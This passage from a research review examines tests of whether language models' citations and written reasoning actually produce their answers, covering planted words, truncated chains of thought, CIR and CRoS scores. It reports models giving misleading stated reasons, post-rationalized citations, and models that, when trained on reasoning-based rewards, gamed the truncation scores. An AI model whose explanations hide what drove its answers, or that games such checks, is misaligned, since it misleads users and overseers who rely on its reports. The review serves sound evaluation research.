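The two kinds of mismatch in this table are not equally strong evidence. Removing the vital signs alone had a small effect, but the model might still have used them, because the collapse and the emergency fluids also suggest that she was seriously ill. The missing mental status is stronger evidence, because the explanations never mentioned it even though removing it changed the answers more than removing any other concept did. Redundancy can't explain that result, since it can only make a concept's effect look smaller.

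A faulty edit could create one, however. Matton and colleagues found that the second model sometimes made mistakes when it wrote the edited questions. Their method can also fail when concepts are closely related, because editing one may change another. In the exam question, one sentence describes the patient as alert, oriented and anorexic. If an edit to her mental status also changed the information about her anorexia, the effect of 0.32 would be partly due to the anorexia.

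The researchers also tested 30 questions designed to invite social stereotypes. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man checks the oven. GPT-4o was asked who is generally incompetent. It almost always answered that this can't be determined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth and kept the actions, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The explanations all mentioned the men's actions, which had an effect of 0.03, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

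Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to avoid judgments when a question mentions a social group. The refusal is sensible, but the stated reason is misleading. Anyone who believed it would expect the model to also refuse the version that omits wealth, where the actions are just as ambiguous.

### What produced the answers instead

In these studies, the answer often did not depend on the quoted or named evidence. It depended on different things in different cases, and some of the tests can't identify them.

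| Likely source of the answer | Case | Main support for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge | Chen and colleagues: the model rewarded only for correct answers | It kept most of its accuracy without any passages |
| Unquoted input | Matton and colleagues: gender, wealth and probably mental status | Edits to these changed the answers, and the explanations left them out |
| Redundant route | Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy: real videos | Covering the named person or object in every frame had a larger effect |
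| Redundant route, probably | Shin and Kim: masked entries in hospital records | A summary of the same record stayed available |
| Redundant route, probably | Sadhu and colleagues: case names in CaseHOLD | The rest of the excerpt still pointed to the same holding |
| Unknown | Sadhu and colleagues: the other three legal datasets | The facts, a habitual answer and ordinary errors are all possible |
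| Unknown | Faizan and Alharthi: the two film directors | The measure mixes changes of wording with changes of answer |

The difference matters to someone who relies on the answers. If a model answers from parametric knowledge, it may keep recommending a drug after the guideline it cites has changed. If it relies on unquoted input, as Model B does with the patient's age, a reader will mispredict its answers for other patients. It is usually less harmful when the input contains the same finding twice. A doctor who checks a cited finding in the record may be checking something the prediction depends on, even though the model could have got it from the summary.

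A few more runs would narrow the possible explanations for the two unknown cases. Asking the legal questions without the facts would reveal a habitual answer, because a model with such a habit would still give the same verdict. For the film directors, it would help to record the probability of "yes" with all ten documents, without the two cited ones, and with none. If the probability stayed high with no documents, the model could have answered from memory.

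## Planting matching words in the wrong passage

In a planting test, the researcher copies a few words of the model's answer into a different passage and checks whether the citation moves there. Unlike a removal test, this leaves the evidence that the model quoted or cited unchanged, and it lets the researcher directly control which passage shares words with the answer.

### Four words at the end of a plot summary

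In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five numbered passages and asked it who plays the Joker in "Batman: The Dark Knight". The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an excerpt from an article on Ledger that states he played the Joker in that film. Passage 4 summarized the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film.

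Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the", four words from the model's own answer, to the end of passage 4 and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt. In the excerpts they print, the answer shares at most three words in a row with the Ledger article and four with the altered plot summary.

The test covered thousands of claims. The prompt requires every sentence to end with exactly one citation, so each sentence and its citation form one claim. A program picks the four consecutive words in the claim that have the most characters in total and adds them to a passage the claim did not cite. After the second run, the program finds the new sentence that shares the most words with the original and checks whether that sentence cites the altered passage.

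### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues designed the test to check one consequence of their definition of a faithful citation. If a model cites a document because it used that document, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on real questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases, often only a name, and can cite several documents for one phrase. It first writes the whole answer without citations, then writes it again with them, so the citations cannot have caused the first version.

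In one example, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two documents. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that text along with the two original documents. A positive result in this experiment can therefore be an extra citation, whereas in Khan and Bhuyan's test the new citation has to replace the old one.

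| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Altered document cited | Share of answers with the phrase | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues reported the percentages in the second-to-last column. The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), has the same results and adds a check on whether the altered documents support the claims.

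The 57% is the rate at which one model cited documents that researchers had altered to attract a citation. It is easy to misread, partly because both versions describe it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a finding about citations in current RAG systems. As Abbas and colleagues point out, a condition designed to provoke a behavior can't show how often the behavior normally occurs. The same applies to Khan and Bhuyan's summary that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful.

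### Subtracting what happens without the planted words

Some citations of the altered passage might have occurred anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a control in which they plant nothing:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

The experiment plants words in three kinds of passage, and the control works differently for each. For a relevant but uncited passage, the control is always zero because removing the four planted words restores the original prompt exactly. The model always picks its most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim.

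To get a random passage, they replace one of the uncited passages with text retrieved for a different question. This changes the prompt before they plant anything, so the control requires new runs. In 7,625 of these runs across four models, the model cited the random passage 17 times, or 0.2%.

The third kind is a passage the model already cites for a different sentence. For this kind, the result depends heavily on what the program counts. The table shows the rates for the Qwen model, and its last four columns all concern this kind.

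| Dataset | Relevant, uncited: attributable | Random: attributable | Already cited: any citation after planting | Any citation without planting | Difference | Attributable, counting only the matching sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 10.8% | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 | 19.7% |
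| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 | 10.6% |

The researchers chose passages that the model already cited, so the citation rate without planting is 100%. The rates of 79% to 90% after planting therefore don't show that the model cites whatever contains its words. On NQ, the model cited all 69 passages before the planting and 58 afterwards. This drop doesn't show that matching words make citation less likely either, because changing the prompt can change the answer and a rate that starts at 100% can't rise.

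The last column avoids the problem by checking only the sentence that the planted words came from. The effect is positive again, although only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation attached to the same phrase, so this error doesn't explain their 55%.

Their percentages have a different weakness because they exclude the 30% to 37% of answers in which the phrase did not reappear. The motive was reasonable, since a citation for a different statement can't be compared with the original citation. But the words' return doesn't show that the planting worked. In Khan and Bhuyan's runs with nothing planted, the four words still reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, because the model had chosen them in the first place.

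Counting only the answers that repeat the planted words can also distort the citation rate. Suppose planting the words leads the model to cite the altered passage in 30 of 100 answers. All 30 repeat the planted words, perhaps because the model copies them from that passage, and so do 20 of the other 70. The citation rate is then 60% (30 of 50) among answers that repeat the words, compared with 30% among all 100.

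Dividing by all cases in the Command R+ experiment gives 9%, 39% and 35%. These figures may be too low, because they count every answer whose wording changed as one that resisted the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan keep every case and look for the most similar new sentence, which is better, but they still use word overlap to find it.

Another limitation of Khan and Bhuyan's control is that it compares planting four words with planting nothing. A matched control would add four words unrelated to the answer. This matters because their prompts seem sensitive to edits in general. In the third variant, 10% to 21% of the altered passages lost all their citations after receiving words that should have attracted one. Some of the citations that moved to relevant passages may also have moved because of the edit rather than the matching words.

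The random variant, which plants the words in a passage about a different subject, is the best available check on this. A citation that shifts for no particular reason is unlikely to land on such a passage. Citations almost never did so without planting, but 2.1% to 10.8% did with it. Matching words therefore do have an effect, though the rates for relevant passages may overstate it.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

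Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether rewarding a model for correct answers also improves its citations. They tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to alternate between searching and reasoning. The training used reinforcement learning and rewarded an agent when a program found that its final answer matched a reference. R-Search also received rewards for steps of its search. This table shows how often each model followed words planted in a relevant but uncited passage.

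| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. The only clear difference was that R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.8 points worse. Modest improvements remain possible, since the interval for Search-R1 on NQ, for example, runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse.

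The result makes sense because the rewards don't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is right. It is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that their medical model cited less reliably after training that rewarded only correct answers.

The agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages and asked for one answer. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so its rate comes from a more selective set of answers. The study also didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the extra training.

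### A moved citation and the source of the answer

Both research teams describe a moved citation as evidence of post-rationalization. The planting test shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but it doesn't show that the model reached the answer without using the passages.

In the Heath Ledger example, passage 1 was in the prompt both times. The model may have taken the name from passage 1 in both runs and then chosen the citation by matching words, or it may have known the name from training. Either way, the citation would move to the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model "knew the answer", but they report no run without the passages, so this is a guess, though a plausible one for such a famous film.

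In the triage example, Model A could cite the wrong passage even if its answer depended on the right one. Suppose it receives the note along with the patient's taxi receipt, and someone has typed "spreads to the left arm" at the bottom of the receipt. Model A might answer "urgent" and cite the receipt. Its answer could still depend on the symptoms in the note, so a doctor could be wrong to conclude from the citation that Model A had ignored them.

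To find out where an answer came from, a researcher has to change the fact itself, as Abbas and colleagues did with their false dates. They similarly explain that planting matching words detects a citation attached without support, while substituting a false value detects an answer produced without using the context.

The two tests can give quite different rates. On QAMPARI, Khan and Bhuyan's planted words drew 9.1% of the Qwen model's citations. Abbas and colleagues found that the same model kept its original value despite the edited passages in only 3 of 124 cases (2.4%). The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and the second covers only claims with a number in them. Still, it suggests that a citation can often follow planted words even when the answer would have followed the passages. Running both tests on the same claims would show how often this happens.

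If the citation doesn't move to the passage with the planted words, that doesn't prove the model relied on the passage it cites either. A model could answer from memory and then look for a passage whose meaning supports the answer. Four matching words at the end of a cartoon plot would not change its citation, so it would pass the planting test every time without having used the cited passage to produce its answer.

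Van Dort and Heuss offer more direct evidence that citing can be separated from answering in a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, they strengthened the internal components involved in deciding whether to cite. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, this restored the citation more than 90% of the time, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. The mechanisms may differ, though, because the intervention changed whether the model cited a single document, while planting matching words changes which of several documents it cites.

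These results also weaken the case for treating shared words as evidence that a model relied on a passage. If a model picks citations partly by matching words, its answers will tend to share words with the passages it cites, whether or not it used those passages to write them. An evaluator who counts shared words may be measuring how the model chose the citation.

### Whether the altered passage now supports the claim

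The planting test assumes that the added words don't make the passage support the claim. This is debatable in the Ledger example, where the plot summary is about Batman and the Joker and now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". Someone who had to answer only from the passages might well read this as a cast note missing its last word. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing such a passage could count as following the instructions, but they did not check a sample by hand to see how often this is the case.

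The problem is probably worse on NQ, where all five passages came from the same document for 37% of the questions. For those questions, words planted in an uncited passage go into another part of the document the model cited. The phrase "Heath Ledger plays the", for example, would fit easily in a biography of Ledger.

In the published version, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which Command R+ had cited an altered document and asked the question again with only that document in the prompt. The model produced the original phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the kind of document. When they supplied all the documents the model had originally cited for the phrase, it did so in 30% to 41% of cases, by their counts.

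They conclude that most of the altered documents did not contain the claim. The gap supports this, but even the documents that the model had cited produced the phrase less than half the time, so a failure to produce it is weak evidence that a document lacks the claim. The successes are ambiguous too, because the model could have remembered the answer or taken the planted words as a hint. Asking the same questions with no documents would have helped separate these explanations.

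If the planted words acted as a hint, the altered document helped cause the second answer. The citation would then point to a cause that doesn't properly support the claim, which is the reverse of a post-rationalized citation to a supporting passage.

The random passages provide another check, since adding the words "Carl Weathers" to a Nixon speech does little to make it a source on *Rocky*. Planting the words in random rather than relevant passages cut the rate by a quarter to a half for the Qwen model, and from 57% to 12% for Command R+. Much of the effect in Command R+ therefore depended on the document's subject, either because the words turned a related document into partial support or because the model is more likely to cite documents on the right topic.

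Position may explain part of that drop. Wallat and colleagues added the random document to the end of the list and left the relevant documents in place. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports an experiment that rotated the order of eight sources. ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini cited it in 57% to 59% wherever it appeared. Khan and Bhuyan kept the altered passage in the same slot, so its place in the list can't explain why a citation moved to it. But they always put the planted words at the end of the passage, and putting them in the middle might have had a different effect.

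### The same words as a list

Planting changes which passage contains the matching words. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) instead kept the words the same and changed their layout. They had GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions by searching the web, and selected 113 pairs of search results in which both pages appeared to support the same fact. They then replayed each conversation with one page altered and had the model regenerate only the final answer.

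In one test, a program turned each sentence in a prose version of the page into a list item, without changing the words or their order. This raised the share of answers that cited the page by 6.7 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 12.4. A difference in lexical overlap can't explain the increase, since both versions have the same words.

However, the increase may not be real. Selvam and Ghosh chose 30 groups of questions for repeated runs. In these groups, the list lowered the citation rate by 1.7 points in the original run and by 8.3 points when they generated the answers again. They conclude that list formatting has no stable effect. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, also found that changes to formatting alone had little effect on which of two sources a model cited first. A source's relevance to the topic and its position in the list mattered most.

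A different comparison in *CITECHOICE* gave a more reliable result. A model rewrote each page once as plain prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the same facts. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (interval 0.20 to 0.84), and the increase was almost the same in the repeated runs. The two versions also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

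About half of the extra citations were for facts that both versions of the page supported, yet the answers stated those facts about equally often with either version. The way a page presents a fact can change how often the page is cited without much changing what the answer says. Selvam and Ghosh measured only the visible citations, so the study doesn't show whether the answers relied more on one version than the other.

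They also measured how much citations vary by chance. When they repeated 120 runs unchanged, 15% of them switched between citing the page and not citing it. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this problem by having the model always choose its most likely next word, but many chatbots choose partly at random. With such a chatbot, a single citation that moves after planting is weak evidence that the planted words caused the move.

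## Cutting the reasoning short

The tests so far changed the text the model received. A truncation test leaves that text alone but cuts the model's written reasoning short, forces an answer, and compares it with the original one. This tests whether the reasoning affects the answer. A quotation in the reasoning can have helped cause the answer only if the reasoning has such an effect.

### How the test works

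Suppose Model A writes four sentences about the triage note before it answers "urgent":

> The patient has no fever. There is "chest pain since Tuesday". The pain "spreads to the left arm". This kind of pain can come from the heart.

The experimenter gives the model the same question and note, pastes in only the first sentence of its reasoning as the start of its reply, and adds words that prompt an immediate answer, such as "Triage category:". The next word is the early answer. The experimenter repeats this with the first two sentences, the first three and all four. If "urgent" is as likely after one sentence as after four, the other three weren't needed for that answer. The test requires control over the text the model continues from, which providers of closed models don't always allow.

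The test, called early answering, comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Chain of thought is the usual name for reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In the paper's example, a model works out 5! by writing the product 1x2x3x4x5 and then its value, 120. The tester keeps the product, removes the rest and prompts the model for its final answer. A model that still answers 120 did not need to write out the result first.

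Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depended heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and very little for others. Dependence was strongest on AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions), perhaps because the models could not do these tasks well without writing out the steps. On most tasks, the answers of larger, more capable models depended less on the reasoning. The models are more than three years old, but later work also links task difficulty to dependence on the reasoning.

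### Averaging over every cut

A newer score summarizes all the cuts in one number. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, call it Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let T be the number of tokens in the reasoning and p_k the probability of the original answer after the first k tokens. Then:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

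JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, it is:

JS(p, r) = h((p + r)/2) − ½·h(p) − ½·h(r), where h(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, it can't exceed 0.69. The table applies the formula to the four sentences above, with a cut after each sentence instead of each token. The probabilities are invented for two versions of Model A, one that works out its answer as it writes and one that takes its answer directly from the note.

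| Reasoning kept | Works it out in writing: P("urgent") | Divergence | Reads the note directly: P("urgent") | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.20 | 0.296 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Sentences 1–2 | 0.40 | 0.165 | 0.92 | 0.000 |
| Sentences 1–3 | 0.70 | 0.041 | 0.92 | 0.000 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.000 | 0.92 | 0.000 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.126 | | 0.000 |

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues interpret a CIR of zero to mean that the answer depends only on the question. In the triage example, the note is part of what they call the question, because it stays in the prompt at every cut. The second version of Model A scores zero even though its answer depends entirely on the chest pain and the left arm.

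The average also depends on where the decisive words occur. Suppose the probability jumps from 0.20 to 0.92 in a single step of a 100-token reasoning text. The CIR is about 0.27 if the jump comes after 90 tokens, but about 0.03 if the same jump comes after 10. A model that quotes the crucial symptom first and then writes three paragraphs of commentary will therefore score low.

### Training that rewards only the answer

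Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used CIR to study what happens to a model's reasoning when training rewards only correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, although the training improved accuracy. CIR rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

A second experiment also suggests that the reasoning with low scores contributed little. The researchers trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where the reasoning model had ended with a CIR below 0.15, and where another model could seldom infer the answer from its reasoning alone, the model that answered directly was 5.3 points more accurate on average. On the other puzzles, it was 18 points less accurate.

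The researchers also fixed the problem, at least on eight puzzles where CIR had ended near zero. They first trained the model to imitate 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning, then rewarded correct answers as before. CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. These puzzles involve matrices, bits and small sudoku grids, with no separate document to quote, so the results concern the effect of the reasoning on the answer, not the effect of any evidence.

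### Cutting around a quotation

To test one quotation, an evaluator can cut just before it and just after it. In the first version of Model A, the sentence that quotes "spreads to the left arm" raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.40 to 0.70. But some of that rise might come from having any further sentence at all. A matched control replaces the quoting sentence with irrelevant text of the same length, such as "The note has several short lines":

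quotation effect = P(answer | reasoning up to and including the quotation) − P(answer | same reasoning with filler in place of the quotation)

If the probability with filler is 0.45, the effect is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25, a little less than the raw difference of 0.30.

The correction can be much larger in a real model. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied Qwen3-8B as a silent participant in a group conversation, where the model had to decide at each point whether to speak. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, which looks like strong dependence, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%.

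The model's default behavior explains much of this. Without any reasoning, it speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, so anything that disrupts its reasoning tends to make it speak. Mendi and Bent therefore attribute the 12.6-point difference between the two rates to the content of the first half of the reasoning. They call this effect modest but reliable for the original model.

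In the same study, where the answer was a single short decision, scores that track how each step changes the answer's probability failed. The model gave its decision a probability near 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted. Triage also ends in a single short decision, so these scores could fail there too, and an evaluator should record the decisions as well as the probabilities.

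The choice of filler matters too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replaces all of the reasoning with a single ellipsis, because earlier work had found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements than a long row of dots. But a single ellipsis is much shorter than the text it replaces. Irrelevant ordinary sentences can match the length of that text without repetition, but they may distract the model, so it is sensible to try several fillers.

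### Reasoning cuts and input cuts together

A quotation is a second copy of something in the note. When an evaluator cuts it from the reasoning, the model can still read the original, so a truncation test alone will often make a quotation look unimportant. Deleting the phrases from the note and letting the model start afresh tests the other arrow. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

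| Quotations cut from the reasoning | Quoted text cut from the note | What this supports | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The evidence affected the answer, at least partly through the written quotations | The cuts disrupted the model in some other way |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | The answer relied on the evidence but did not need the written copy | The model went back to the note only because the copy was missing |
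| Answer changes | Answer stays | The answer depended on the written words, but the model did not need that passage to produce them | The reasoning cut disrupted the format |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The quoted text was not necessary, as in post-rationalization | Other evidence would have been enough on its own |

The second outcome is the easiest to misjudge. A model's answer can depend directly on the evidence even when it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, as in the second version of Model A. That version correctly quotes the symptoms its answer relied on, so a doctor could use the quotations to predict its answer for the next patient accurately. An evaluator who ran only the truncation test might wrongly dismiss those quotations as irrelevant to the answer.

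In the third case, the evaluator should read the new reasoning. The model may have found the same fact elsewhere in the input, as Shin and Kim's clinical model probably did, or it may have supplied the fact from memory. Model B would produce the fourth outcome.

To help separate the rival explanations, the evaluator does one more run, deleting the phrases from the note but pasting in the original reasoning, quotations included. An ordinary removal test has to leave out the old reasoning, but this run tests whether the written copy is enough. The version of Model A that works things out in writing might still give "urgent" a probability of 0.90, while the version that reads the note directly might drop to 0.37. If the answer stays the same when either copy is removed but changes when both are, each copy was sufficient.

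Little published evidence of this kind exists for clinical text. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed ways of scoring how models reason about patients. They found only one clinical study that removed parts of the reasoning to test their effect, and it used multiple-choice questions. Their search was not exhaustive, but the gap is notable because many systems in this field display their reasons.

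### When the last line gives the answer away

A related test keeps the reasoning at full length but puts errors into it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this test can be badly misleading when the reasoning ends with a line such as "The answer is 24".

Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, along with worked solutions, and corrupted one third of each solution at a time by changing numbers and operations. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, while corrupting the last third lowered it by 76 points. Most of that drop came from the model copying a wrong final number, so it does not show that the important reasoning happens at the end. When Garcia removed the answer line and left the other steps in place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

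The copying could override correct working. When the steps were correct but the last line was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer in all 200 cases. Among larger models, Qwen3-14B did so in 48% of cases, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30% and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%. The problem may be small in the strongest current models, but many published studies use models in the range where it is large.

Garcia also ran a truncation test on reasoning that Qwen2.5-3B wrote itself. The model got 2% of the problems right after its first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% after the full reasoning. It needed the steps to solve the problems. But when correct steps ended in a wrong last line, the same model would follow the last line, so the two tests measure different things.

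If the triage reasoning ends with "so the case is urgent", an evaluator who deletes the quotations but keeps that sentence will probably see no change in the answer, however much the quotations contributed. The evaluator can instead compare two versions of the reasoning, one that stops just before a quotation and one that stops just after it. This avoids the problem as long as the conclusion comes later, because neither version contains the conclusion.

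Garcia recommends three checks for studies that corrupt reasoning: measure accuracy with the question alone, record where the reasoning states its answer, and test the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning separately. When the task includes a document, the first check should include the document but no reasoning. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy could come from losing either the document or the reasoning.

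### Rewarding a model for needing its reasoning

If outcome rewards leave some reasoning with no effect on the answer, an obvious remedy is to reward the model when cutting its reasoning short changes the answer. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added CIR to the reward, CIR rose and accuracy stayed about the same.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, got a worse result from the same idea. They trained Gemma-3-4B, another small open model, on a logic puzzle and a number puzzle with several rewards, then tested it on five other kinds of puzzle. Another model judged which reasoning steps were informative.

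| Reward added to correctness | Average length of reasoning | Informative steps | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 tokens | 52% | 41.8% |
| Early answering | 350 tokens | 41% | 34.2% |
| CIR | 316 tokens | 31% | 34.2% |
| CRoS (reordered steps) | 1,762 tokens | 54% | 46.8% |

Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned to exploit the way truncation is scored. If the reasoning contains little useful information until the end, the model can only guess after almost any truncation, so the score is high. The formula also gives a higher score to reasoning that settles the answer late and then stops, since every token after that point adds a near-zero term to the average. The two studies may not conflict. The CIR reward lowered the Gemma model's accuracy by only 2 points on new examples of the puzzles used for training, and most of the drop appeared on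 unfamiliar puzzles.

The truncation score also depended on where the reasoning revealed the answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues varied where they inserted one answer-revealing sentence in otherwise identical reasoning, and the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. Garcia found the same weakness in a different test.

Their alternative, CRoS, shuffles the steps instead of removing any:

CRoS = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(shuffled orders)

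Here, ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and a high score means that the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. The score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12 when the revealing sentence moved, but it is on a different scale, so the ranges are not directly comparable. Models trained with CRoS also acknowledged that a planted hint had influenced their answer in 34.0% of cases, compared with 18.8% after training on correctness alone.

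However, CRoS made the model follow misleading hints more often (0.218 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.139 for correctness alone) and decline fewer unanswerable questions. It also suits puzzles better than quotations. "Chest pain since Tuesday" and "spreads to the left arm" mean the same in either order, so a model could depend on both and still score close to zero.

Mendi and Bent's attempt failed in another way. They gave their conversational model a bonus whenever truncating its reasoning changed its decision, but the reward had no filler control. Over three training runs, the difference between filler and truncation was 6.3 to 11.0 points, no better than the 12.6 before training. They suspect that the model could earn the bonus by depending on having some reasoning present, regardless of its content.

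### When the reasoning matters

Difficulty explains a large part of these mixed results. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, cut off everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

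| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often as the questions got harder. DeepSeek's model, which learned from the output of a model trained to reason at length, followed fewer errors overall and did not show the same steady rise. How often a model follows an error evidently depends on its training as well as the difficulty of the questions.

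The errors were wrong numbers in the math problems and wrong statements in the others, so Jia and Mu also put wrong numbers into a hard arithmetic task. Gemma followed 64.5% of them, compared with 3.9% on school math. The 40.9% for BBH is probably too high. When two people checked a random sample, the rate was 24% for BBH, 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K. The order is unchanged, but the gap between BBH and MMLU is smaller.

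Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks a model ignores its own reasoning. Their test supports only the narrower claim that a model can ignore one wrong step, because the model could keep writing after the error and redo the calculation. Garcia's truncation results on the same kind of school math show that this is different from not needing any steps. Forcing an early answer is a better test of whether the model needs its reasoning than letting it continue freely, which is better for testing whether it can recover from a mistake.

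Text written after a model has settled on an answer can't have helped to settle it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly nine open models favored the correct answer at each step, based on the models' internal states. They compared this estimate with whether the text had already stated the answer, and the two matched at only 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they classified, 58.0% were steps where the estimate hardly changed while the model kept writing.

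Replacing the text at such steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that much of that text had no effect. Cutting the reasoning at such steps also gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random step. This is weaker evidence, because steps written after the answer has settled may come later than a random step, so cutting there would leave more of the useful reasoning in place.

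Other decisions form late. In Mendi and Bent's study, a classifier that read the model's internal state could barely predict whether the model would speak until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. Until then it scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing, while predictions from the words of the conversation alone scored 0.63. At the end of the reasoning the classifier scored 0.98, though by then the reasoning may have stated the decision outright. After the same model was trained to decide without reasoning, a classifier scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything.

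Chest pain that spreads to the left arm is a textbook emergency, so a capable model would probably answer "urgent" no matter where its reasoning was cut short. The same model might depend heavily on its written reasoning for a patient with vague symptoms and six interacting drugs. A hospital that ran the truncation test only on textbook cases would learn little about how much the model depends on its reasoning for the patients whose cases a doctor is most likely to check by reading it.

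## Attribution methods: estimating which input text contributed to the answer

An evaluator running a removal test has to choose what to remove, and usually starts with the text the model quoted. If the answer depended on something else, the test shows that the quoted text wasn't necessary but doesn't show what was. An attribution method scores every part of the input by its estimated contribution to the output. A good one applied to Model B would rank the patient's age first, even though the rationale never mentions it.

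Some of these methods remove many different parts of the input and compare the results. Others calculate scores from a single run, using quantities inside the model such as attention weights and gradients. Researchers can also change a model's internal values during a run and measure the effect on the output.

### Choosing which output to explain

Every attribution score estimates what caused a particular piece of output, called the target. When a response contains a quotation, the target can be the answer, the quoted words or the whole response, and the choice of target can reverse the result.

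Suppose Model B writes "urgent" first and the two quotations afterwards. With the full note, its probability of quoting exactly those words is 0.8. Deleting the phrases from the note might lower that probability to 0.0001, because the model could no longer copy them. The table shows how much each deletion lowers the natural logarithm of the target's probability.

| Target | Deleting the two quoted phrases | Deleting the age |
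|---|---|---|
| The answer "urgent" | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| The quoted words | 8.99 | 0.00 |
| Both together | 9.00 | 1.12 |

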